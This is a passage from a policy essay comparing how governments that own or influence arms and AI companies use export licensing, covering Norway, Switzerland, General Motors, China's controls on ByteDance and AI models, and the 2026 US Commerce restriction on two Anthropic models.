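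The Norwegian ministry that licenses Nammo's exports doesn't own the company, and it stopped sales to the Emirates only after almost three years of war in Yemen. Wallonia, where one minister is responsible for both FN Herstal and its export licences, took almost five years to refuse licences for the Saudi air force. The comparison only slightly favours Norway's separation of owner from licensing authority, because Saudi Arabia mattered far more to Walloon factories than the Emirates did to Norwegian ones. Even if Nammo had made all the arms Norway sold to the Emirates in 2016, those sales would have been only about 2 percent of its turnover.

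Norway's decisions on arms for Ukraine are a better comparison with Switzerland. In February 2022 the Norwegian government set aside its long-standing practice and gave Ukraine 2,000 M72 anti-tank weapons, a type that Nammo makes. From January 2024 it allowed Norwegian companies to sell arms directly to Ukraine. NATO governments without stakes in arms companies did the same, so state ownership is a poor explanation for these decisions, although they benefited companies that the Norwegian state partly owns. Norway is a NATO member and has no duty of neutrality. Its cabinet could reinterpret a policy resolution, whereas the Swiss cabinet was bound by a statute and a treaty obligation.

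### How far separation can go

Under the OECD's guidelines on state-owned companies, a government should not only separate ownership from regulation but also publish the goals it sets, let boards run their companies, and refrain from changing the goals privately. Norway comes close to this. Switzerland publishes its goals for RUAG, but the Swiss defence ministry is both an owner and the company's main customer.

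The separation does not extend to the cabinet in either country, and the cabinet can settle any disagreement between the ministries. This hardly matters for routine applications, because ministers never see them. For difficult applications, the separation mainly ensures that an official whose job does not depend on the company's profits gives a written opinion before the politicians decide. In the Swiss case, that opinion was SECO's rejection of February 2023. A cabinet that wanted to approve the tanks would have had to overrule its own officials on a point of law.

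### General Motors and the reluctant shareholder

Another approach is for the government to restrain itself as a shareholder. In 2009 the US Treasury rescued General Motors with about $50 billion and received roughly 60 percent of the reorganised company. A White House fact sheet of June 2009 set out how the government would behave:

- It would sell its shares as soon as practicable.
- It would impose any conditions at the start, when the company asked for help.
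- It would then stay out of daily operations and put no government employees on the board.
- It would vote only on core matters, such as choosing directors and approving major transactions.

The government largely kept to these rules. It sold its last shares in December 2013 at a loss of more than $10 billion, although it could have waited for a better price. But the rules did not bind Congress. Within days of their publication, Representative Barney Frank persuaded the company to keep open a parts depot in Massachusetts that it had planned to close. Sixteen years later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick intervened similarly over the Granite City steel plant, this time backed by a golden share.

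The principles restrained the government as a shareholder but did not cover its role as a regulator. The federal road safety agency oversaw General Motors throughout. It declined to investigate the company's faulty ignition switches in 2007, before the rescue, and again in 2010, during it. Ownership can't explain the first decision, so it probably doesn't explain the second. When the agency pursued Toyota over runaway cars in 2010, some critics suspected the government of helping its own carmaker. Good conduct as an owner could not dispel that suspicion, because the same administration controlled both the shares and the agency.

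The Commerce Department's stake in Intel is even more passive than the Treasury's was in General Motors, but the department has made no comparable promise to sell.

### Statute, courts or separate ministries

In Switzerland, the statute did more than the separation of ministries to stop the sale of tanks for Ukraine. The owner had no objection, allies were asking for the tanks, and the cabinet could have overruled SECO had the law allowed it. The same government approved a sale when the buyer promised to keep the tanks out of Ukraine. Having separate ministries helped because the owner had to wait for a formal answer, but without the statute it would only have led to a disagreement for the cabinet to settle.

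Norway separated its roles as owner and licensing authority more cleanly, and its export rule was more flexible. It stopped Nammo's sales to the Emirates late, and dropped its policy against arming countries at war within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Many people will think the Ukraine decision was right, but it shows that a cabinet can do what it wants when both ministries obey it and the rule is flexible.

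Courts played no part in either country's decisions. RUAG accepted the refusal, and companies that depend on a ministry's goodwill rarely sue it. In Wallonia, the Council of State did matter, because campaigners brought cases and the minister had to show he had weighed criteria such as human rights. Judges are less necessary for enforcing a flat ban, because officials can see for themselves that an application breaks it.

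A flat ban is harder to keep in place, however. The Swiss rule forced the cabinet to refuse sales that much of the country wanted to allow, and in less than three and a half years parliament and the voters replaced it with one that gives the cabinet more discretion.

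## China's shares in ByteDance and its controls on exporting algorithms

China's government has wide discretion over technology exports. Its commerce and science ministries can add a technology to the export control list by publishing a notice, and in August 2020 they added the kind of algorithm that TikTok depends on. The state also owns 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. This is the closest precedent for a government that holds a special share in an AI software company and also controls the export of its main product.

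### The algorithm goes on the list

TikTok's recommendation algorithm picks the next video for each user based on what that person has watched. In August 2020 the first Trump administration ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, after reviewing ByteDance's purchase of the app Musical.ly. ByteDance was already talking to possible American buyers, according to the law firm Steptoe.

On 28 August China revised its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The revision added "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis", as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministries put this entry in the restricted section, so ByteDance could still export the technology if the government agreed. Pillsbury noted that a sale of TikTok might now need Chinese approval if it involved exporting algorithms.

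On 3 September a journalist asked the commerce ministry whether it meant to delay the sale. Its spokesman, Gao Feng, replied that the list targeted no specific firm, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *China* (2020). The revision did cover much more than TikTok, adding 23 restricted items, including speech synthesis and software for marking exams, and changing the technical details of 21 others. Officials can hardly have drafted all that in the two weeks after Trump's order, but they could easily have added a line covering TikTok in that time.

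American courts blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok that autumn, and the sale lapsed before anyone learned how Beijing would decide.

### What the 1 percent share allows

According to Business Insider India, the Chinese state began using "special management shares" in 2013 to loosen its hold on business without giving companies full autonomy. The stakes are often only 1 percent, but they can bring a board seat and influence over business decisions.

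The state's stake in a ByteDance subsidiary was registered on 30 April 2021, according to a corporate database cited by Reuters (Yang and Goh, 2021). The buyer belongs to three state bodies: a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the national broadcaster and the investment arm of Beijing's city government (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). It paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. At that price the whole subsidiary would be worth about $31 million, although it ran some of the main Chinese services of the country's most valuable start-up. The state evidently paid a token price and did not buy the share for the dividends.

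The state and ByteDance may have agreed on the share before it was registered. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Reuters report that the two sides reached agreement in late 2019. If so, they did so before Washington tried to force a sale of TikTok and before China put export controls on the algorithm, and only the registration came later.

The share lets the state appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, an official at the internet regulator. The Financial Times reported that Wu has a say over business strategy, according to The China Project. Sayari, which sells corporate data, describes such stakes in a marketing brief as a veto over strategic decisions, but one director out of three can block a decision only if the company's rules allow it.

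Investors and lawyers in China told Oster and Osawa, of The Information, that the purpose of the state's stake was to increase oversight of social media and news. They expected other platform owners, such as Tencent and Alibaba, to be treated similarly. The choice of subsidiary supports their explanation, because that company holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. According to Euronews (2021), the deal gave the state no stake in TikTok, because ByteDance keeps its overseas business in a different part of the group.

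At a congressional hearing in March 2023, Representative Dan Crenshaw asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Chinese Communist Party controlled the company. Chew said no, and Crenshaw pointed to the golden share in ByteDance (The Wire China, 2023). On the same day, China's commerce ministry said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and so need a licence. Chew could fairly say that the state held no shares in TikTok, but the ministry was claiming the power to decide whether ByteDance could sell it, and that power did not depend on owning shares.

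### What China licensed in the TikTok settlement

A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app. In September 2025, after talks in Madrid, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the two governments had agreed on an approach that included licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property. He said China would review the technology export under its own law.

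TikTok signed the agreement in December 2025, according to NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025). The deal closed the next month. Chew told staff that new investors would own half of an American joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX would have 15 percent each. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold 30.1 percent, and ByteDance would keep 19.9 percent. The joint venture would retrain the algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle would oversee security.

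China therefore allowed an American company to use the algorithm without requiring ByteDance to give up ownership. Neither Wang nor Chew stated the licence's price or duration. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025), a hostile commentary, also reports that the Chinese government approved the deal.

In August 2026 Washington lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices. *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, quoted experts who took this as proof that the earlier restrictions had mostly been about ownership.

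### The share or the list?

China's export control list explains the outcome much better than the state's share does. The list covered the algorithm regardless of who owned ByteDance, so China could have required an export licence without holding any share, and officials could withhold that licence in the negotiations. The state's director sat on the board of a subsidiary that ran Chinese services, and there is no public sign that he took part in the talks over TikTok. If the algorithm had not been on the list, he might have objected to a sale, but he probably could not have stopped one by a holding company above the subsidiary.

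Beijing has many informal ways to press a Chinese company, so it might have got its way without either its shares in ByteDance or its export controls. But the export control list gave officials a legal basis that foreign buyers and the American government had to take into account.

The share may have done more to hurt TikTok abroad than to help the state control its exports. Crenshaw used it as evidence of party control over TikTok, in which the state held no stake. Suspicion of the Chinese state has outlasted the American settlement. *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the two countries called for TikTok's EU business to pass to European owners, citing the Chinese state's access to data. TikTok says the plan has no merit. Intel has warned of similar distrust. If a European sale included the algorithm, ByteDance would probably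 need another licence from Beijing.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

In a second case that supports the same conclusion, Chinese officials reversed a foreign takeover using only their regulatory powers. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. Manus, a Singapore-based company founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding and market research by itself.

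On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would assess Meta's takeover of the AI startup Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. The ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports and foreign investment (Business Today, 2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the takeover. Its statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*.

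The planning agency acted under the rules for reviewing foreign investment, which took effect in 2021. The Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this is probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector. Meta had said the two teams were already "deeply integrated", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), so the order meant taking apart a combined business.

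Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again to comply with regulators "in specific parts of the world" and warned that some users might lose their data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

Evidence that China restricted travel is weaker. The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026) says Manus executives reportedly faced limits on leaving the country during the review. The planning agency's one-line decision doesn't mention travel. If the report is accurate, China was controlling the movement of people with know-how, which most licensing offices can't do.

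### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI laboratory, took little state money until the autumn of 2026. That October, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* described a funding round that included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to a Chinese summary, Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), state investors supplied about 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan raised, up from 2 percent in DeepSeek's first round. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and a national AI investment fund.

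DeepSeek has not published these figures, but company records support part of the account. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found China Mobile, China Telecom and an entity under Citic Securities among the registered investors.

Eastmoney also reports that state investors provided about 19 percent of the total money raised in the two rounds. According to Yicai Global, the partnership that holds the new investors' shares owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. If state investors hold 27 percent of that partnership, they own about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek through it, roughly half the percentage stake that the US government holds in Intel. Their investment of about 1 billion yuan in the first round would add slightly to that stake.

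The national AI fund's voting rights in DeepSeek may matter more than the size of its stake. In DeepSeek's first funding round, investors had to put their money into an entity held by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless the company went public sooner. Only the fund was exempt. Tencent had to accept these terms even though it invested ten times as much as the fund. As at ByteDance, the state got greater rights than the size of its investment would have earned. Eastmoney doesn't mention a board seat or a veto, so the fund may have only an ordinary vote.

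### Limits on releasing models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the model developer Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. The report, which AsiaOne repeated in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), did not come from an official announcement.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries formally proposed adding 40 technologies to the same catalogue that covers recommendation algorithms, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment. The commerce ministry said, as it had in 2020, that the revision does not target anyone in particular, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic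 technologies* (2026). It said it wanted to stop misuse such as AI-written malicious code.

The Commerce Ministry's spokesman told Xinhua that the rules' treatment of different ways of taking a model abroad would depend on whether restricted technology moves out of China (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
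| Online, through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As an open release that anyone can download | Automatic licence or similar |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| On other servers abroad | Export licence |

The rules do not cover technology that a company has already published. The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents used in defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

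Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said the thresholds for large models are more than 10^26 floating-point operations of training computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The account is closer to an official source than a press leak is, but its statement is not a legal text.

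While the draft is pending, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, giving the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. They must also register when a foreign party gains ownership or control of technology held in China. This could bring a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus under export control as well as investment review.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another model developer, had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. DeepSeek registered within a week of the notice, in the same month that reports of its new state funding appeared. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because MiniMax registered just as fast and the ministry promises almost immediate approval for open releases in general. Both companies already had users abroad, as *China won’t stop its AI from going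 global* (2026) points out, so the announcement confirmed that they could continue their existing business there.

The government has a strong reason to keep approving such releases. In July an industry ministry official said that people worldwide had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). China can't recall those copies, so the new rules can only affect later models. Outsiders may find it hard to detect any real restriction, since officials could quietly persuade a laboratory to keep its best model at home, as they reportedly discussed in July.

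## How the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, four months before China proposed controls on exporting large AI models, the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco company. The US government has no reported shareholding in Anthropic, so officials were not acting to protect the value of the state's own shares.

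Claude Mythos 5 is good at finding security holes in software. When Anthropic first released a Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected companies and agencies, which would use it to repair their own systems. Claude Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic opened it to the public in the second week of June.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, about a week before Fable came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to give the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before release. Officials can then test the model's hacking abilities against classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and help the developer choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance,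 as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes.

The White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The review period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

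Agencies had until August to set up the formal process, so no agreed procedure existed when Fable was ready. Anthropic gave the government a preview anyway. The company says American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. The model had therefore been through something like the voluntary review before Commerce restricted it.

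### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the kind BIS had used to restrict chip sales by Nvidia and TSMC. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

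Anthropic could not reliably check the nationality of its hundreds of millions of users, so it switched off both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship, presumably so that it could exclude foreigners if it had to.

Some of the people who lost access were doing work that Washington wanted done. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering defensive work, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts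 Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and daily talks followed. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept his distance. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this had reduced friction (reported in Fortune, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the decision. Fable stayed under the restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

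On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others find them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

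Lutnick warned that he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The Commerce Department removed the licence requirement instead of granting Anthropic a licence, after getting promises that covered the two restricted models and others Anthropic had yet to release. When Nvidia wanted permission to sell chips to China, the president had asked for a percentage of the revenue. The government got cooperation from Anthropic, which doesn't appear in any budget but may be worth more to the government than revenue.

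### The reasons each side gave

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that the models would end up serving the military intelligence services of China, Russia or other countries that worry Washington, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no facts to support this.

Concern about a reported way around Fable's safeguards prompted the restrictions. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Semafor also mentions warnings from other companies, and Baran mentions NSA reviewers.

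Semafor reports that officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry explains why Lutnick also restricted Mythos, which the public could not use, whereas a failure in Fable's safeguards does not. It is also much closer to the legal ground Lutnick cited, and it would explain why every institution on the list of 26 June was American.

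Officials also blamed Anthropic's reaction. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), and the administration told Axios that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

Anthropic responded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It wrote that the technique involved had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that no tester had found a general method of defeating Fable's safeguards, and it doubted that any company could make a model impossible to misuse. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

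Anthropic objected that the block came without a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", though it did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release.

Outsiders can't settle the technical disagreement, because Commerce has published no assessment. The claim about GPT-5.5 matters most, because if a model already on sale had the same abilities, restricting Fable would have denied foreign spies very little. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, and whether he had tested other models by the same standard. They also wanted to know whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause the model voluntarily before the formal order (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*,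 2026).

### Does using a model from abroad count as an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported capabilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use.

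Both provisions fit awkwardly. The regulation covers a short list of countries, so to apply it to a programmer in Toronto, the government would have to argue that Anthropic could not tell who was using an account, or that any user might pass on the model's answers. The statute requires an interagency process and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had met those requirements.

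Even if the provisions apply, Commerce still had to show that export law controls this kind of model. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. Four months later the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, arguing that it stifled innovation, and it has not enforced the rule since. Commerce therefore had no working entry on the control list that covered Fable.

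It had to treat the models as "technology" in the general sense, which the statute defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item. Lutnick did not name that item. The definition in the regulations includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before systems like Fable existed.

Fable's customers never receive its weights. When a user in Canada types a request, a server runs the model and sends back text. An export usually means sending or taking something out of the country, and the weights had not moved.

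That leaves the deemed export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable is not a release. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that theoretical or potential access is not one, because neither reveals the underlying technology. Fable users do not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

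BIS had taken the same position on cloud computing. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export control when it involved no transfer of technology or source code. Companies still rely on these opinions, which remain on BIS's website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power.

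*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the government's legal authority plausible but finds the facts murky. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), written by an export lawyer, sets out the argument for the government's side, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a cautious government stops the transfer first and judges the technical merits afterwards.

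Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's individual answers are technology, if they contain what someone needs to make a controlled item. Users do receive these answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

Commerce could argue instead that access gradually gives away the model through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. This comparison helps only for users inside the United States, because sending a program abroad is an export in any form. Distillation may also be much easier than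 reverse engineering.

Anthropic had a possible defence in the rule that exempts software already widely available to the public. That defence would be hard to combine with the argument that access is not a release, since Anthropic had made only the use of Fable public and kept the software to itself. If the government argues instead that letting someone use a model amounts to handing over its technology, it faces the difficulty that Anthropic had already handed Fable to the general public.

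| Who gets access | What they receive | Commerce's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee in the US who works with the weights | The weights | Probably good, as a release of technology |
| Foreign company that gets a copy to run abroad | The weights | Good, if the weights count as a controlled item |
| Foreign customer abroad using the hosted model | Answers | Doubtful, given BIS's own opinions on cloud software |
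| Foreign national in the US using the hosted model | Answers | Doubtful, because it depends on calling access a release |

Sanctions law might have reached further, since American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But that law protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury, which enforces sanctions, has no equivalent of a private letter telling one company that it needs a licence. China's draft rules of October 2026 leave online use uncontrolled, roughly as BIS used to.

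### A lawsuit without a ruling

The legal question nearly reached a court when Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and its product depended on Anthropic's models. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside.

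Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 export control act and emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also claimed that Fable's answers were informational materials that the government may not restrict.

A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge has ruled on that question, or on whether hosted access is an export.

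Anthropic did not challenge the controls in court, although it was already suing the Pentagon over another matter. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by negotiating. The advice is probably sound for any one company, but it leaves the government's reading of the law untested in court. Officials can end a customer's lawsuit by lifting the restriction and still threaten the next company with the same kind of letter.

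### One department's decision

The June letter did not go through interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that none was required. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm. According to S&P Global, he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is in another part of the Commerce Department. The same department therefore assessed the model, wrote the order, negotiated with the company and decided when the danger had passed. Unlike an ordinary licence applicant, Anthropic got no review by other departments and, by its own account, no details of the concern.

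The best argument for this arrangement is its speed. A weakness in a publicly available model could cause harm within days, whereas an ordinary application takes about two months. That argument is stronger for the first few days than for the period afterward. Mayer Brown points out that once Commerce knows which technical features worry it, it could publish a temporary entry on the control list that applies to every developer. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

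### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit a release but did not order it to. On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. The company described the limit as a "short-term step" taken at the government's request while the administration worked out a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

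The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down Anthropic's best products. It is impossible to tell how much that influenced OpenAI, which also had commercial and safety reasons to stay on good terms with officials. Foreign customers were shut out of both companies' newest models at the same time, Anthropic's under export law and OpenAI's by agreement.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that by October the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

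### Was Anthropic singled out?

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its earlier refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk to national security, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) observed that by June the company was on one government list as too dangerous for the government's own use and under another department's controls as too dangerous for foreigners.

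Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the lack of any public reason for choosing Anthropic encouraged this suspicion. It gained support on 27 August, when federal judge Rita Lin, ruling in the Pentagon case, found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its criticism, as Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the record that officials had submitted to justify their actions "slim".

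The ruling was about the Pentagon's measures, so it is not direct evidence of Lutnick's motives. In a narrower case before the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic apparently lost before a three-judge panel. In October it asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon 2026).

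Several facts fit the retaliation theory poorly. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon continued. It accepted promises about security, with no reported concession on military use. The government also limited GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the action against Anthropic. But OpenAI never had to withdraw a product from existing users. Amodei's absence seems to have eased the talks, which suggests that personal hostility mattered at least a little. Plausibly, the security worry was real, and months of bad relations made officials less willing to give Anthropic time.

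Amazon's warning does not appear to have had a simple commercial motive. As a large investor in Anthropic, Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown, and it may have expected the warning to lead to a repair. Its researchers found the weakness by testing the model, which any capable customer could have done. As with Kongsberg and Noricum, the government did not learn of the problem through a shareholding. Here, however, a shareholder passed on damaging information about a company whose value it wanted to protect. If the state had been the investor, officials who learned of the weakness would have had to weigh the same potential loss.

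### Export controls as leverage

Officials soon described export controls as a way to make voluntary review work. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler in July what would compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the June order.

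Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further in October. He is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and is responsible for its relations with the laboratories. When The Information's reporters asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were and cited past limits on exporting encryption (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He also said that Anthropic had refused to pull back its model after the government learned of the weakness, and was under export controls within two hours.

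Curi counts Michael among the officials who worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition, and Michael has criticised companies that ask the government to regulate them. Export controls may appeal to such officials because they need no new law and apply to one company at a time.

That use is hard to reconcile with the provision Lutnick cited, which lets BIS act on a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A laboratory's refusal to cooperate is not evidence of such a risk. If another company challenged a letter like Anthropic's, its lawyers would probably quote Michael.

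## What a government stake in an AI company would change

On 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump said the government might take shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. If the government did take shares, it could cut off a laboratory's foreign customers while also sharing in the revenue from them.

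### Who would own what

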